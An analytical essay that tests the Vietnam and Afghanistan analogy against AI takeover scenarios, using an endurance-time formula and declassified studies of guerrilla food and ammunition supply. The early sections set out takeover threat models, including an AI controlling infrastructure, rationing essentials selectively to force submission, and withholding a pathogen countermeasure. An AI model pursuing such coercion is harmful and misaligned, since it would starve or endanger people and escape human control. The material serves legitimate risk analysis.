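# Urban Dependence on Power, Food and Logistics Networks Compared with the Self-Sufficiency of Afghan and Vietnamese Guerrillas

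## Why Afghanistan and Vietnam are cited against AI takeover, and the reply

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. Those who take the possibility seriously usually expect such systems to have better weapons, faster planning and more information than any human opponent. A common objection is that sides with similar advantages have lost wars before, and the usual examples are Vietnam and Afghanistan.

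In South Vietnam, the communist-led guerrillas whom Americans called the Viet Cong fought alongside the North Vietnamese army against the government in Saigon. The United States backed that government with more than half a million troops at the peak. American forces left in 1973, and Saigon fell in 1975. In Afghanistan, the mujahideen, a loose collection of Islamic resistance groups, fought the Soviet army from 1979 until it withdrew in 1989. The Taliban later fought an American-led coalition for twenty years and retook Kabul in 2021. The objection to AI takeover relies on the popular picture of farmers with rifles outlasting a superpower, which leaves out a good deal, including the North Vietnamese army.

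### Patel's objection

In the 2023 episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised both wars with Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term consequences of advanced AI. Shulman had been describing routes to a takeover, including hacked computers, engineered pathogens, robot armies and bargains with human factions. About fifty minutes in, Patel pointed out that the Taliban had beaten the Americans with rifles five or six decades old, though they suffered more deaths than they inflicted. He added that the Viet Cong also had very old technology and came from a very poor society. He asked whether these wars showed that better technology doesn't necessarily decide a conflict.

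The two wars are a good counterexample to the inference that superior weapons lead to lasting control of a population. They don't show that the weaker side can protect itself from destruction, and Patel himself granted a few minutes later that nuclear weapons would "technically" have won either war if winning had been the only goal. The occupiers wanted a population that they or their allies could govern, and they could not get one without sacrificing more than they were willing to.

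Shulman's own answer concerned surveillance and the restraints on occupying armies. A different answer starts with how the fighters ate.

### The reply from infrastructure dependence

Guerrillas in the Mekong Delta and Helmand could eat food grown nearby, whereas most people today rely on truck deliveries that depend on working fuel, telecoms and payment systems. An AI that controlled those systems could stop the deliveries. On this view, the Viet Cong and the Taliban are weak evidence of what a resistance in Chicago or Shanghai could do.

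The reply contrasts a subsistence insurgency with a population that depends on networked infrastructure. A subsistence insurgency is an armed revolt whose fighters live mainly on food and goods from the rural population around them. Networked infrastructure includes electricity, piped water, fuel, telecoms, payments, food distribution and any other system that works only while its distant parts keep working together.

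There seems to be no standard statement of this reply, though many people have probably thought of it. Survivalist advice comes fairly close. SurvivalBlog's *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI* says that the best place to be during an AI takeover is an off-grid farm or ranch with gravity-fed spring water, and that any vehicle or appliance with an internet connection puts its owner at risk. The advice rests on the same idea, that dependence is the weakness, and tells households to end it. The post is very weak evidence, however. It also said that the spring and summer of 2026 were perhaps the last chance to move, and they passed without a takeover.

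Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, made a related but more serious argument during the Vietnam War. In *Viet Nam* (1968), he argued that the American war effort had driven so many peasants into the cities that a revolution based on the countryside was losing its base. The communist strategy, which came from Mao, was to win the villages and then isolate and overwhelm the cities, and he reasoned that it would fail if enough villagers left. The share of South Vietnam's people under government control had risen in three years from a little over 40 per cent to 60 per cent or more. Huntington attributed this largely, perhaps wholly, to people moving into cities, since the government had gained little ground in the countryside. He suggested that the United States might have found the answer to wars of national liberation "in an absent-minded way", and called it "forced-draft urbanization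 and modernization". *The South Vietnamese Homefront* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, supports at least his account of the movement of people. It also describes an American presence that depopulated the countryside and forced peasants to flee.

Huntington's argument, however, depended on political control and not on food. City dwellers lived under Saigon's more or less continuous authority, and the Viet Cong had so far failed to win them over. He wrote that time was increasingly on the government's side. The government fell seven years later, but it fell to regular North Vietnamese divisions with tanks and artillery, and Huntington had already noticed that the Viet Cong were coming to depend on the North for men and supplies. Its fall could mean that forced urbanization failed, or that the village guerrillas could no longer have won by themselves.

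The reply needs four premises:

1. The guerrillas in Vietnam and Afghanistan endured because they and the people around them could feed and supply themselves.
2. Most people today cannot do this.
3. An AI could gain control of the systems that supply them.
4. Such control would end resistance.

If the guerrillas were self-sufficient and modern populations are not, that is enough to weaken Patel's analogy. Concluding that resistance to an AI would fail also requires showing that the AI could keep control of the supply systems and that people would give in when it did.

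The claim that the guerrillas were self-sufficient is vague, because growing their own rice is different from making their own mortar shells. It also blurs the difference between guerrillas in the strict sense, who are local, often part-time fighters who feed themselves, and main forces, which are full-time units that others must supply. Insurgents in both wars had external support (arms, money, food or other supplies from abroad) and sanctuaries, usually across a border, where they could rest and resupply out of their enemy's reach. During the Vietnam War, American intelligence tried to estimate how much of the Viet Cong's food was local.

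If outside support mattered more to the guerrillas than local farming, the reply as stated would rest on a false premise. This would help the sceptic less than one might expect, because people resisting a worldwide takeover might have no foreign sponsor and no safe border to cross. If some governments remained independent, however, they could again provide support and refuge.

The claim about AI control depends heavily on what "control" means. From here on, infrastructure control means the lasting ability to decide who receives a service, against the wishes of its human operators. An attacker who can cause a blackout does not yet have this control, because the operators may restore service by manual fallback. Manual fallback means running the system by hand, on site, when operators have lost or no longer trust its automatic or remote controls.

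### How rural the guerrillas' countries were

Judging whether modern populations are unusually dependent on supply networks is partly a matter of counting how many people live in cities. South Vietnam was 80 to 85 per cent rural in the early 1960s, according to Huntington. By 1968 he put about 40 per cent of the population (6.8 million of 17.2 million people) in cities of 20,000 or more, though he admitted that nobody knew the true figure and wrote elsewhere in the same article that half the population was still in the countryside. Refugees made up about 1.5 million of the increase in the cities, and at least as many other people had come without passing through a camp. The Viet Cong therefore began the war in one of the more rural societies of the time, but the 85 per cent figure was out of date by the Tet offensive, their attack on the cities in early 1968.

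Afghanistan's rural share changed less. FAO's *Rural population and its share in total population*, a table from the UN's food and agriculture agency, puts it at 84 per cent in 1979–81, when the Soviet war began, and at 82 per cent a decade later. Country Studies' *Afghanistan* cites a UN figure of 81 per cent for 1993 and counts over 35,000 rural settlements against sixty-four urban centres, of which probably no more than ten were true cities. UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, estimates that 20 per cent of Afghans lived in urban areas in 2001, the year the Taliban lost Kabul. It also warns that there are no reliable data on Afghan urbanization, so differences of a point or two between these figures are not meaningful.

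*World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, puts 45 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people in cities, 36 per cent in towns and 19 per cent in rural areas. That 19 per cent is not comparable with the 84 per cent for Afghanistan, because the UN has just changed how it counts.

Under the new method, UN DESA explains, statisticians divide each country into one-kilometre squares. A city is a continuous cluster of squares with at least 1,500 inhabitants per square kilometre and at least 50,000 people in total. Towns and semi-dense areas need at least 300 inhabitants per square kilometre and 5,000 people in total. All other areas are rural. The older figures use each country's own definition, and these vary widely. UN DESA mentions population thresholds of 200 in Denmark and 50,000 in Japan. Many countries in Central and Southern Asia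 count what the new method calls towns as rural. Some of Afghanistan's rural 84 per cent would probably be classed as town dwellers in a new count today.

By national definitions, 42 per cent of the world's population is rural in 2025, which is the figure to compare with the older ones. For the time of the wars, the 2001 revision of the UN Population Division's *World Urbanization Prospects* gives a world rural share of 62.1 per cent in 1975 and 52.8 per cent in 2000.

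| Place and date | Rural share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam, early 1960s | 80–85% | Huntington |
| South Vietnam, 1968 (outside cities of 20,000 or more) | about 60% | Huntington |
| World, 1975 | 62% | UN Population Division |
| Afghanistan, 1979–81 | 84% | FAO |
| World, 2000 | 53% | UN Population Division |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | about 80% | UN-Habitat |
| World, 2025, national definitions | 42% | UN DESA |
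| World, 2025, new UN definition | 19% | UN DESA |

So even with the changed definition, most people today live differently from Afghan villagers, though the gap is smaller than it appears from the headline number. Afghanistan in 1980 was about twice as rural as the world is now. It was also much more rural than the world average at the time, so the guerrillas' countries were unusual even then.

The global percentage of people living in rural areas is the wrong statistic for judging whether some people somewhere could hold out as the Taliban did, because an insurgency does not need most of humanity. On national definitions, about 3.4 billion people live in rural areas today, up from 2.5 billion in 1975, and even the stricter new count gives about 1.6 billion. According to UN DESA, more than half the population is still rural on the new count in 26 countries, including Laos, which borders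 Vietnam.

The second caution is that people who live in the countryside don't necessarily grow their own food, so a high rural share is only a rough sign that a population can feed itself. Rural areas are the most common type of settlement in France and Poland, yet a French villager presumably buys most of his food from a shop supplied by truck. The sign was probably fairly good in Afghanistan, one of the world's most rural countries. UN-Habitat contrasts subsistence living in the Afghan countryside with life in the cities, where people need cash for nearly everything and the poor depend on casual day labour. Food insecurity was higher in Afghan cities than in rural areas, and the urban rate rose from 27 per cent in 2007–08 to 34 per cent in 2011–12.

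### Endurance time

Rural shares give no indication of how long anyone could hold out. For that one needs endurance time, the length of time a group's stores of an essential last, given what it uses, what it produces and what still reaches it. Let S be the stores, c the amount the group uses each day, p the amount it produces locally each day, and a the amount that the controller lets through each day, willingly or by failing to stop it. The stores shrink by c − p − a each day, so the endurance time in days is

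T = S / (c − p − a)

If p + a is at least as large as c, the stores never run out.

A hypothetical city has seven days of food in its shops, warehouses and kitchens, and grows 2 per cent of what it normally eats. If the unit is one day's normal consumption, S is 7, c is 1 and p is 0.02. With no deliveries, T is 7 / 0.98, or 7.1 days. If the controller lets in half of what the city normally eats, T is 7 / 0.48, or 14.6 days. T would also be 14.6 days with no deliveries if everyone ate half as much. If the controller let in half and everyone also ate half as much, the food would not run out, because 0.52 would arrive or grow each day and people would eat only 0.5.

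Local production helps a city much more when a blockade is partial than when it is complete. Raising local production (p) from 2 to 20 per cent of normal use, which would be very hard for a city, extends its endurance under a complete blockade only from 7.1 days to 8.75. But if deliveries continue at 80 per cent of normal use, the same increase lets the city hold out indefinitely instead of for 39 days.

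By contrast, a farming district that produces 110 per cent of its needs never runs out of food even if nothing comes in, and it could feed a further tenth of its own number, including fighters. An enemy gains nothing by stopping deliveries. He has to reduce p by destroying crops or moving the farmers away, or ration food where people receive it. Armies have tried all of these against rural guerrillas in campaigns to keep food from insurgents, known as food denial. In terms of the formula, the reply to Patel is that p was close to c in the Afghan and Vietnamese countryside and is close to zero in a modern city.

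The formula applies to one essential at a time, and the essential with the shortest T sets the limit. A city with a week of food and a day of stored water will run out of water tomorrow unless it has another source. Essentials also depend on one another. Pumped water needs electricity and a mechanized farm needs diesel, so a district that grows 110 per cent of its food in a normal year may drop below 100 per cent once the fuel is gone. Losing fuel would reduce the harvest less for a farmer who ploughs with an ox.

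T is the day the stores run out. People do not die that day, and they may never surrender. They can live for weeks on very little food, though only for days without water, and they can leave, barter, slaughter livestock or drink from the river. The formula also assumes that everyone shares equally, which no hungry city has done. It gives a rough idea of when the pressure becomes severe, but how people respond depends on politics and morale.

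### Destroying, interrupting and rationing

Whether controlling infrastructure would end resistance depends a good deal on how the controller sets *a* to zero.

Destroying a service means wrecking equipment, such as a power grid's large transformers or a waterworks' pumps, and the effect can last for months. But everyone connected to the system loses the service, including anyone whose cooperation the attacker wants and perhaps the attacker itself, since AI systems also run on electricity. The attacker then has little to offer in exchange for obedience, because it cannot promise to restore a service whose equipment it has destroyed.

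A cyberattack or a roadblock can interrupt a service for a while but leave most of the equipment intact. If the interruption is shorter than the endurance time T, stores don't run out, and people mostly experience it as a nuisance. To do more harm, the attacker must keep operators from restoring the service or interrupt it again before people can restock.

During the Tet offensive, the Viet Cong cut many of the routes into South Vietnam's cities, most notably the roads and waterways between the Mekong Delta and Saigon. Huntington read this as an apparent effort to isolate the cities from one another and from the countryside. Lightly armed people can attack networks too, but stopping the traffic did not enable the Viet Cong to run it or to decide which parts of Saigon received food.

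Rationing means keeping the service going and deciding who gets how much. It is the most demanding of the three, because the controller must hold the system over time, maintain it, and find people or machines to operate it. It also gives the most leverage, because it allows selective denial, in which the controller withholds an essential from chosen people or places while still supplying others. If the controller keeps its word, a person who submits can be sure of being better off than one who doesn't. In the interview with Patel, Shulman described a similar incentive, in which an AI releases a lethal pathogen and gives the countermeasure only to those who surrender, but he made no claim there about food or power.

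One argument for rationing over blunter methods is that general deprivation reaches civilians before fighters. Fighters are usually a small share of the people who eat. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of the example city and have first claim on food, because they have guns or because their neighbours support them. The 2 per cent of its food that the city grows for itself would then be twice what they need, indefinitely, while everyone else's stores would run out after about a week. Hunger may not reach the fighters at all until the people who shelter and inform them have fled, died or turned against them.

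A besieger hopes that civilians will turn against the fighters, and they may. They may also blame whoever cut off the food. Cutting off supplies only to the fighters would avoid part of this problem, but the controller would have to know who the fighters are and stop other people from feeding them. A guerrilla can share his mother's ration, and an electricity meter records use at an address without showing which residents are fighters.

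## How the Viet Cong were fed and supplied: wartime intelligence estimates

The reply to Patel assumes that the guerrillas in Vietnam could feed and supply themselves. American intelligence agencies had a practical reason to check this, because bombing or patrols might stop supplies from outside South Vietnam. Their analysts used captured documents and interrogations of prisoners and defectors. The government has since declassified many of their studies.

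These studies are one side's inferences about its enemy, and their authorship is not always clear. The logistics study of April 1967 comes from the CIA's files, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, probably wrote it, since it refers several times to that agency's data and earlier work. The CIA's *The Viet Cong Eceonomy* (the spelling is the archive's) is undated, though its latest prices are from November 1966. The machine-read scans also contain mistakes. In the released text of *The Viet Cong Eceonomy*, the confirmed strength of the communist main forces "more than doubled" from 18,000 in mid-1965 to 105,000, which would be nearly a sixfold increase. The original figure may have been 48,000, which differs by one digit and would fit the sentence.

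### The rice tax

According to the CIA's economy paper, the Viet Cong had predominant influence over 25 to 30 per cent of South Vietnam's rice land in late 1966. That land produced 700,000 to 950,000 tonnes of rice a year. Taxes on farming provided about 80 per cent of the Viet Cong's tax revenue. According to the paper's calculations, a tax of about 3 per cent on the harvest in these areas would have been enough to feed the regular forces.

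The calculation is fairly sound. UNO Digital Humanities Projects' *Captured Vietcong weapons*, a university exhibit, gives a ration of 20 kilograms of rice a month, citing the memoir of Truong Nhu Tang, a senior Viet Cong official. For 105,000 men that is 25,200 tonnes a year, or 2.7 to 3.6 per cent of the harvest. The April 1967 study used a larger ration, 2 pounds per man per day or about 27 kilograms a month, which would raise the share to between 3.7 and 5.0 per cent.

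*Viet Cong Logistics* (Holliday and Gurfield, 1968), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, gives the fullest account of Viet Cong rations. In one captured document, the rice ration for infantry was 500 grams a day when camped in the mountains and 750 grams when moving or fighting. That is 15 to 22.5 kilograms a month, so 20 kilograms is realistic. The 2-pound figure was probably generous, or it included other food.

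A more serious uncertainty is whether the 700,000 to 950,000 tonnes were milled rice or paddy (unmilled rice). Holliday and Gurfield estimated that 100 kilograms of paddy gave 58 kilograms of milled rice, so the necessary tax would be much higher if the harvest figure were for paddy. The figure was probably for milled rice. Holliday and Gurfield cite an American aid agency's figure of about 5 million tonnes of paddy for national consumption in 1966. Between 25 and 30 per cent of that would yield roughly 730,000 to 880,000 tonnes of milled rice, which is within the CIA's range. Even if the harvest figure were for paddy, the tax needed would be under 9 per cent, assuming the heavier ration and the smaller harvest.

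The Viet Cong usually took 10 to 15 per cent. According to the economy paper, they used it to build reserves for a growing army, help feed other troops, buy other goods and replace stocks their enemies had destroyed. These losses may have been very large. The CIA's *The Communist Logistics System in South Vietnam*, from about December 1966, reported 6,000 tons of food destroyed and 2,900 captured between 12 May and 31 July of that year. That is about 110 tons a day, nearly as much as the April 1967 study estimated the regular forces ate. Armies tend to overstate such totals, but even half that amount would explain much of the gap between 3 per cent and the actual tax.

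It is less clear how much villagers resented paying. Holliday and Gurfield describe a tax scale in the Mekong Delta that ran from 5 per cent on the smallest taxable harvests to 25 per cent on the largest. The poorest farmers were exempt, though officials asked them to give what they could. Families also put aside a handful of rice at each meal, which women or guerrillas collected once or twice a month to feed the village guerrillas and officials. One farmer said he had paid 450 of the 960 bushels he harvested in tax, and then stopped farming.

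Davison (1967), in *Some Observations on Viet Cong Operations in the Villages*, found that rising taxes had led some villagers to flee and others to grow only what their families needed. However, about two thirds of his roughly 200 interviews were with defectors, who had more reason than most to complain. The CIA, in its economy paper, saw no sign that resentment was strong enough to stop rice collection.

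### An army in a rice surplus

The RAND case study of Dinh Tuong, a province in the delta, best shows how easily farmers could support soldiers. Holliday and Gurfield examined about half of the province, where the 693 men of the 514th Battalion moved between 33 campsites. They estimated that the Viet Cong controlled roughly 100,000 people and 31,700 hectares of rice land there. The land would have produced about 70,700 tonnes of paddy a year, and the people on it would have eaten about 40,000 tonnes of it.

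Local production (p in the endurance formula) was almost 1.8 times civilian consumption (c). At 750 grams of milled rice per man per day, the 514th needed about 330 tonnes of paddy a year, or 1 per cent of the surplus. Even the estimated 2,400 or so Viet Cong troops in the whole area would have needed less than 4 per cent. The exact surplus is uncertain because the calculation relies on the assumption that the Viet Cong controlled the same share of the land as of the people, but the surplus would have to have been many times smaller than estimated for the troops to go hungry.

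Holliday and Gurfield estimated that growing a tonne of paddy in Dinh Tuong took 35 man-days. A person ate about 400 kilograms a year, so a farmer could grow his own rice with two weeks' work. Much of this work fell in a few busy periods, when the army could not take labourers away without damaging the crop.

The Viet Cong also avoided keeping much food in one place. A typical depot held five to ten tons, and one order required units to leave two thirds of their stock with villagers. Holliday and Gurfield describe a raid in mid-1966 in which American and South Vietnamese troops seized a month's rice supply for a Viet Cong division, which replaced it in five days. According to a former staff officer of the division, it could generally replace captured stocks within ten days, depending on the amount and the available transport.

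### Guerrillas and main forces

The CIA's economy paper expected guerrillas to be self-sufficient in basic supplies, "like the civilian population", whereas main forces needed "extensive logistical support".

Many guerrillas were more or less part of the civilian population. One told his interviewer, "During the day I worked in the field watching buffalo and farming." At night he guarded his village and spread propaganda. Holliday and Gurfield had figures for eight districts, which together had 10,173 guerrillas and militiamen. Only 894 of these counted as full-time guerrillas, and almost 7,000 were village militia. Feeding such people would hardly have been a separate task from feeding their villages.

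Guerrillas often lacked weapons, and in one district only one in five had a rifle. A guerrilla might start with 35 to 50 cartridges, after which he had to capture more or wait about a week for the district to send some. Fighters brought back empty cartridge cases for workshops to reload. In the smallest workshop in the RAND study, three workers in a villager's house made about 30 mines and three muskets a month from sheet iron and gunpowder. Larger shops recovered explosives from unexploded American bombs. This limited self-sufficiency could support only sporadic fighting.

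Main forces needed regular deliveries. Regiments were supposed to keep a month's rice in reserve, and each soldier carried seven days' supply. Their commanders still wanted them to grow some of their own food. A captured document for 1966–67 required each man to be self-sufficient for two months of the year, which other documents defined as 20 days of farming or similar labour. Units in Quang Tri, the northernmost province, had to support themselves for eight months. These quotas don't show how much food the units actually grew. In the division that lost a month's rice in 1966, only about one squad in each regiment was growing food, and most of those men were ill or needed a rest.

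### Feeding troops in the highlands

The Viet Cong controlled enough rice for all their troops, but much of it was far from the main forces. Only 15 per cent of the regular forces were in the delta, according to the CIA's late-1966 logistics paper. The South Vietnamese army divided the country into four corps zones, from I Corps in the north to IV Corps in the delta, and the Americans used the same zones. According to the CIA's economy paper, all the recent growth in the main forces had been in I Corps, II Corps and the northern part of III Corps, all of which grew less rice than they needed. Supply was hardest in the Central Highlands, where villages could be five days' walk apart and the local staples were manioc, maize and sweet potatoes.

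Boats did much of the carrying in the delta. In the highlands most of the rice had to go on people's backs, and porters eat. Holliday and Gurfield derived a formula for this. Suppose that each porter carries a load L over one stage of the route and returns the same day, and that he eats f of it. To deliver a quantity R each day, the last stage needs R/(L − f) porters. The stage before must also bring up the food that the last stage eats, so it needs more porters by a factor of k = 1/(1 − f/L), and the same applies to each earlier stage. Over s stages the total number of porters is

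P = (R/L)(k + k² + … + kˢ)

The 514th Battalion ate 518 kilograms of rice a day. In Dinh Tuong its nearest food store was about ten kilometres away, and the study calculated that 22 porters could keep it supplied. The same battalion would need about 930 porters if its rice had to travel 20 stages of 12 kilometres each, with each porter carrying 20 kilograms and eating one kilogram a day. The porters would outnumber the soldiers and eat almost twice as much rice as they delivered. These numbers are illustrative, and the study's own version increases the number of porters by more than half to allow for escorts and lost time. A surplus in the delta was therefore not much use to a regiment in the highlands.

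The Viet Cong met this problem during a campaign in the southern highlands in early 1966. The province of Quang Duc did not have enough rice for its own troops, let alone for the regional forces that had come to help. The soldiers were not starving, but there were too few labourers to bring rice in, so at least a third of the combat strength spent February and March carrying it instead of fighting. Both the CIA's economy paper and the RAND study report this episode, probably from the same captured document, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Holliday and Gurfield attribute the shortage to scarce game and the South Vietnamese government's crop spraying.

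The communists bought rice in Cambodia because it was much closer to the highlands than the delta's rice, and the 700-mile border was poorly guarded. The April 1967 study reported that Prince Sihanouk, Cambodia's ruler, had authorized the sale of 20,000 and possibly 30,000 tons in 1966. The analysts were not certain how much rice was delivered, but they thought the communists could have received 20,000 tons, or about 55 tons a day, and possibly more. The economy paper, written a few months earlier, gave similar tonnages but described the extent of the Cambodian government's involvement as uncertain.

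Only part of this rice fed the army in South Vietnam, since some went to the troops and porters who ran the supply routes in southern Laos. The CIA's late-1966 logistics paper estimated that if the troops in the worst deficit provinces had eaten only Cambodian rice, they would have needed 25 to 30 tons a day, about 20 per cent of the main forces' food. So Cambodia probably supplied a minority of the rice, but it supplied troops whom the delta could not easily feed. According to the April 1967 study, Cambodian rice also freed the routes from North Vietnam for other cargo.

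### Ammunition

The most detailed attempt to separate local from outside supply is in the April 1967 study. It put the total needs of the regular forces at 165 to 185 short tons a day, of which 50 to 70 came from outside South Vietnam. (A short ton is 2,000 pounds, or 907 kilograms.) The upper figures break down as follows:

| Supplies | Total, short tons a day | From outside | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
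| Food | 122 | 29 | 24% |
| Weapons, signal and medical supplies | 31 | 11 | 35% |
| Ammunition | 31 | 31 | 100% |
| All | 184 | 72 | 39% |

The figure of 29 tons for outside food rests on the study's assumption that troops in I and II Corps, about 60 per cent of the total, got half their rations from abroad. That assumption was based partly on individual reports but mainly on the estimate of Cambodian shipments, so an error in that estimate would also make the 29 tons wrong.

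The ammunition figure depends mostly on how often battalions fought. The analysts multiplied the amount carried by each battalion and its supporting units by the number of battalions, and assumed that a unit used a third of its supply in a day of combat. They took that fraction from earlier studies and had no good evidence for it. They estimated from American monthly reports that each battalion fought one day in 15. If battalions fought only one day in 45, the ammunition figure would fall to 10 tons a day and the total from outside to 51. The monthly results varied even more, from 11 tons a day in April 1966 to 75 in October.

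An earlier calculation shows the same problem. The CIA's *Estimate of VC and PAVN Requirements for Logistic Support Needed from Abroad* covered 110 battalions and assumed that they needed no foreign food. It estimated that the communists needed 12 tons a day from abroad if each battalion fought once in 35 days, and 125 tons if each fought once in three days. The communists could to some extent choose between these figures, because a force that controls how often it fights can reduce its ammunition needs when supplies are short, though it cannot reduce its food needs by much.

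The Viet Cong relied on ammunition from outside partly because their weapons had improved. Guerrillas with captured American or French rifles could use captured cartridges, but by 1967 the main forces had Chinese and Soviet weapons, which American 7.62-millimetre ammunition did not fit. According to the study, local workshops could make mines, grenades and some mortars and rocket launchers, but nothing more sophisticated. The table leaves out grenades for lack of data, so the 100 per cent figure refers to cartridges, shells and rockets.

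### The routes from the North

Most of the supplies from North Vietnam came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. A porter interviewed by RAND had marched 12 kilometres between two of the trail's stations each day, often carrying 45 kilograms. He thought there might be 18 such stations, each moving about three tonnes a day. About 60 per cent of this was food and medicine, which fits the need to feed people along the way. By 1967 trucks also used the network heavily.

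The April 1967 study estimated that about 90 per cent of the outside supplies travelled overland. Constant American air attacks slowed the road traffic, but the communists needed little of the network's capacity. Using it fully would have taken 20,000 vehicles in North Vietnam and 4,800 in Laos. About 2,000 carried supplies in the North Vietnamese panhandle, and there were 300 to 400 in Laos. For more than 120,000 men, 50 to 70 short tons a day is roughly a pound each. The study found no acceptable evidence that shortages had seriously curtailed communist plans, though it expected supply to be a growing worry for them.

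Truces also helped the North move supplies. During one pause in the bombing for Tet, the Vietnamese new year, small craft carried an estimated 21,000 tons to two places on North Vietnam's southern coast. At 70 tons a day, that would meet the need for outside supplies for 300 days, although some of it may not have been going south.

American analysts badly misjudged another supply route, through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. In a memorandum of July 1968, republished by The Black Vault, a website for declassified papers, the CIA judged that military shipments to the port were consistent with Cambodia's own needs. American military intelligence in Vietnam thought that more of these arms were going to the communists. Both agencies had to rely on indirect evidence. A CIA memorandum on the question listed prisoners' reports, sampans full of arms near the border, and heavier communist firepower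 in the southern half of the country.

The military was closer to the truth. In *Cambodia's Role in Shipping Arms to Communist Forces in South Vietnam, 1966–70*, published in the CIA's own journal, Richard Mobley writes that the agency had underestimated the traffic. After a task force reviewed newly obtained documents, the CIA revised its estimates for December 1966 to April 1969 and, by Mobley's account, effectively conceded the argument. The CIA's *Cambodian Problem* describes evidence that China and Cambodia had an agreement, in force for about the same period, to move munitions through the port.

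The error matters less for the April 1967 study than it might seem, because that study calculated what the communists needed, not what arrived by each route. But it means closing the Ho Chi Minh Trail alone would not have cut off their ammunition. They had support from North Vietnam and China, and much of it reached them through two neighbouring countries.

### What "local" supplies included

Some of the supplies that the studies count as local came from the other side's economy. American intelligence officers believed in April 1967 that the Viet Cong could buy almost anything in Saigon. Holliday and Gurfield list purchases that one supply group reportedly made between October 1965 and April 1966, mainly in Saigon and its Chinese quarter, Cholon. The purchases included 33,200 litres of petrol, almost 47 kilometres of cloth, more than 6,000 batteries and one refrigerator. Villages near an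 army camp sometimes sent a few dozen women to market, each to buy a little food, so that nobody would notice the total amount.

The Viet Cong also used networked infrastructure, including ports, fuel deliveries and city shops that the South Vietnamese government and the Americans kept running. They could do without much of it for a time, and they often wore old clothes and sent messages by courier. Still, their lives would have been harder if their enemies had completely controlled the sale of goods in Saigon. Holliday and Gurfield cite an assessment that the South Vietnamese government's attempt to control such goods was ineffective.

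The balance was also shifting towards outside supply. The April 1967 study's figures imply that North Vietnamese regulars in the South rose from about 28,700 to 47,100 between April and November 1966, while the Viet Cong's regular strength rose only from 79,000 to 80,600. North Vietnamese battalions increased from 50 to 92. The Viet Cong then suffered heavy losses in the Tet offensive of 1968, and northern regulars did a growing share of the fighting. The 1966 and 1967 estimates therefore probably understate how much of the later war effort came from outside.

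If all outside supplies had stopped in early 1967, the guerrillas in the delta could have gone on eating as before and fighting with mines, grenades and booby traps. The main forces there would have had enough rice, but their Chinese and Soviet rifles would have become useless once the cartridges ran out. In the highlands, the main forces would have had to move closer to the rice or use many more soldiers as porters. The war effort was self-sufficient in labour and, overall, in food, but only partly in medicine and simple weapons, and hardly at all in modern ammunition. The reply to Patel is right about how the village guerrillas ate, but it doesn't explain how the main forces kept fighting.

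## How the mujahideen and the Taliban were fed and supplied: field studies

Researchers have learned about guerrilla supply in Afghanistan mostly by interviewing fighters, farmers and truck drivers. Ali Jalali and Lester Grau, retired soldiers working for the US Marine Corps, drew on interviews with dozens of mujahideen for *The Other Side of the Mountain*, their book on the Soviet war of 1979–89. The book is more informative about how supply worked than about the quantities moved, and they ran out of time to meet several famous commanders, including Ahmad Shah Massoud. Much of the fieldwork on the American-led war of 2001–21 concerns taxes, so the Taliban's finances are better documented than their food supply.

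### The mujahideen in their villages

At first the mujahideen lived in the villages they defended, and the villagers fed and housed them. They were unpaid volunteers who fought for their religion and their *qawm*, a community based on kinship, locality or sometimes occupation. After a battle they went home, which Jalali and Grau count as a weakness because commanders could not hold a force together long enough to exploit a victory. But the fighters were easy to feed because they mostly ate at home, like the village guerrillas in the Mekong Delta.

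Afghanistan had about 17 million people, so even 150,000 fighters would have been less than 1 per cent of the population. As in South Vietnam, a small food surplus could have fed the fighters if it was in the right places.

Nobody knows exactly how large the surplus was. The Swedish Committee for Afghanistan's *The agricultural survey of Afghanistan* (1988) began to appear in Peshawar, Pakistan, the month Soviet troops started to leave. Later volumes covered farm power, crop yields, fertilizer and seeds. In 1997, a mission from FAO and the World Food Programme still had to start from official crop areas for 1967/68. It updated them with 1992 satellite data and then made a deduction for war, mines and displacement. Any comparison with "pre-war" harvests is therefore rough.

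The villages never supplied everything. Even early in the war, weapons and ammunition came from local bazaars or from Iran and Pakistan.

### After the villagers fled

Soviet attacks on farms and irrigation eventually emptied many rural areas. More than a third of the population became refugees. The economist Ghaussy cites a UN count of 2.3 million in Iran alone, and many others moved within Afghanistan.

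Fighters in the emptied areas could no longer easily live off the land and had to bring in their own food and fodder for their animals. According to Jalali and Grau, the mujahideen set up large supply bases in the mountains near Pakistan and hid smaller stores outside towns and villages. They then had to defend the large bases, which gave Soviet aircraft and artillery a target that had not existed when villagers fed the fighters.

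Carrying food was possible, but it used scarce transport. Jalali and Grau cite an old American army manual that gives a mule's load as 250 to 335 pounds (113 to 152 kilograms). If each fighter ate half a kilogram of flour a day, one mule with the lighter load could feed ten men for about 23 days, and the group would need 16 such loads a year. This ignores any fodder the mule carried for itself, which would matter most on long routes without grazing.

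Sixteen loads of flour is not much, but each took the place of a load of ammunition. The mujahideen were acquiring heavy machine guns, mortars and rocket launchers, which used far more ammunition than rifles. Meanwhile, Soviet air strikes and mines were killing the pack animals. The United States sent mules from Missouri, but these ate more than the local animals, carried less and died sooner.

### Supplies and refuge in Pakistan

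Mujahideen groups received weapons free in Pakistan, but getting them home was expensive. Commanders often had to trade what they had received for what they needed. They then hired commercial hauliers, who used donkeys, mules, camels and pickup trucks. Some commanders set up their own transport and found that the hauliers were cheaper.

Tribes and factions took a toll, often 10 per cent of the goods, each time another group's load entered their territory. Groups deep inside Afghanistan lost perhaps 40 per cent of their supplies to other mujahideen on the way. These two figures from Jalali and Grau are roughly consistent, since five successive tolls of 10 per cent would take 41 per cent of a load.

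Mujahideen leaders in the interior preferred cash because local bazaars still sold food, mines and ammunition in the middle of the war. Saudi Arabia usually gave cash, whereas Western governments preferred to send goods. Some groups also raised money from gemstones and narcotics. However, some of the munitions in the bazaars had presumably come from the same foreign donors through other groups.

The mujahideen also took supplies from the enemy. In 1987, according to one of the commanders involved, about 100 mujahideen raided an Afghan army garrison in Kandahar. Sympathizers inside had put a ladder against the wall for them, and they left with hundreds of weapons. The commander may have exaggerated the number, but he had little reason to make up the detail about the ladder.

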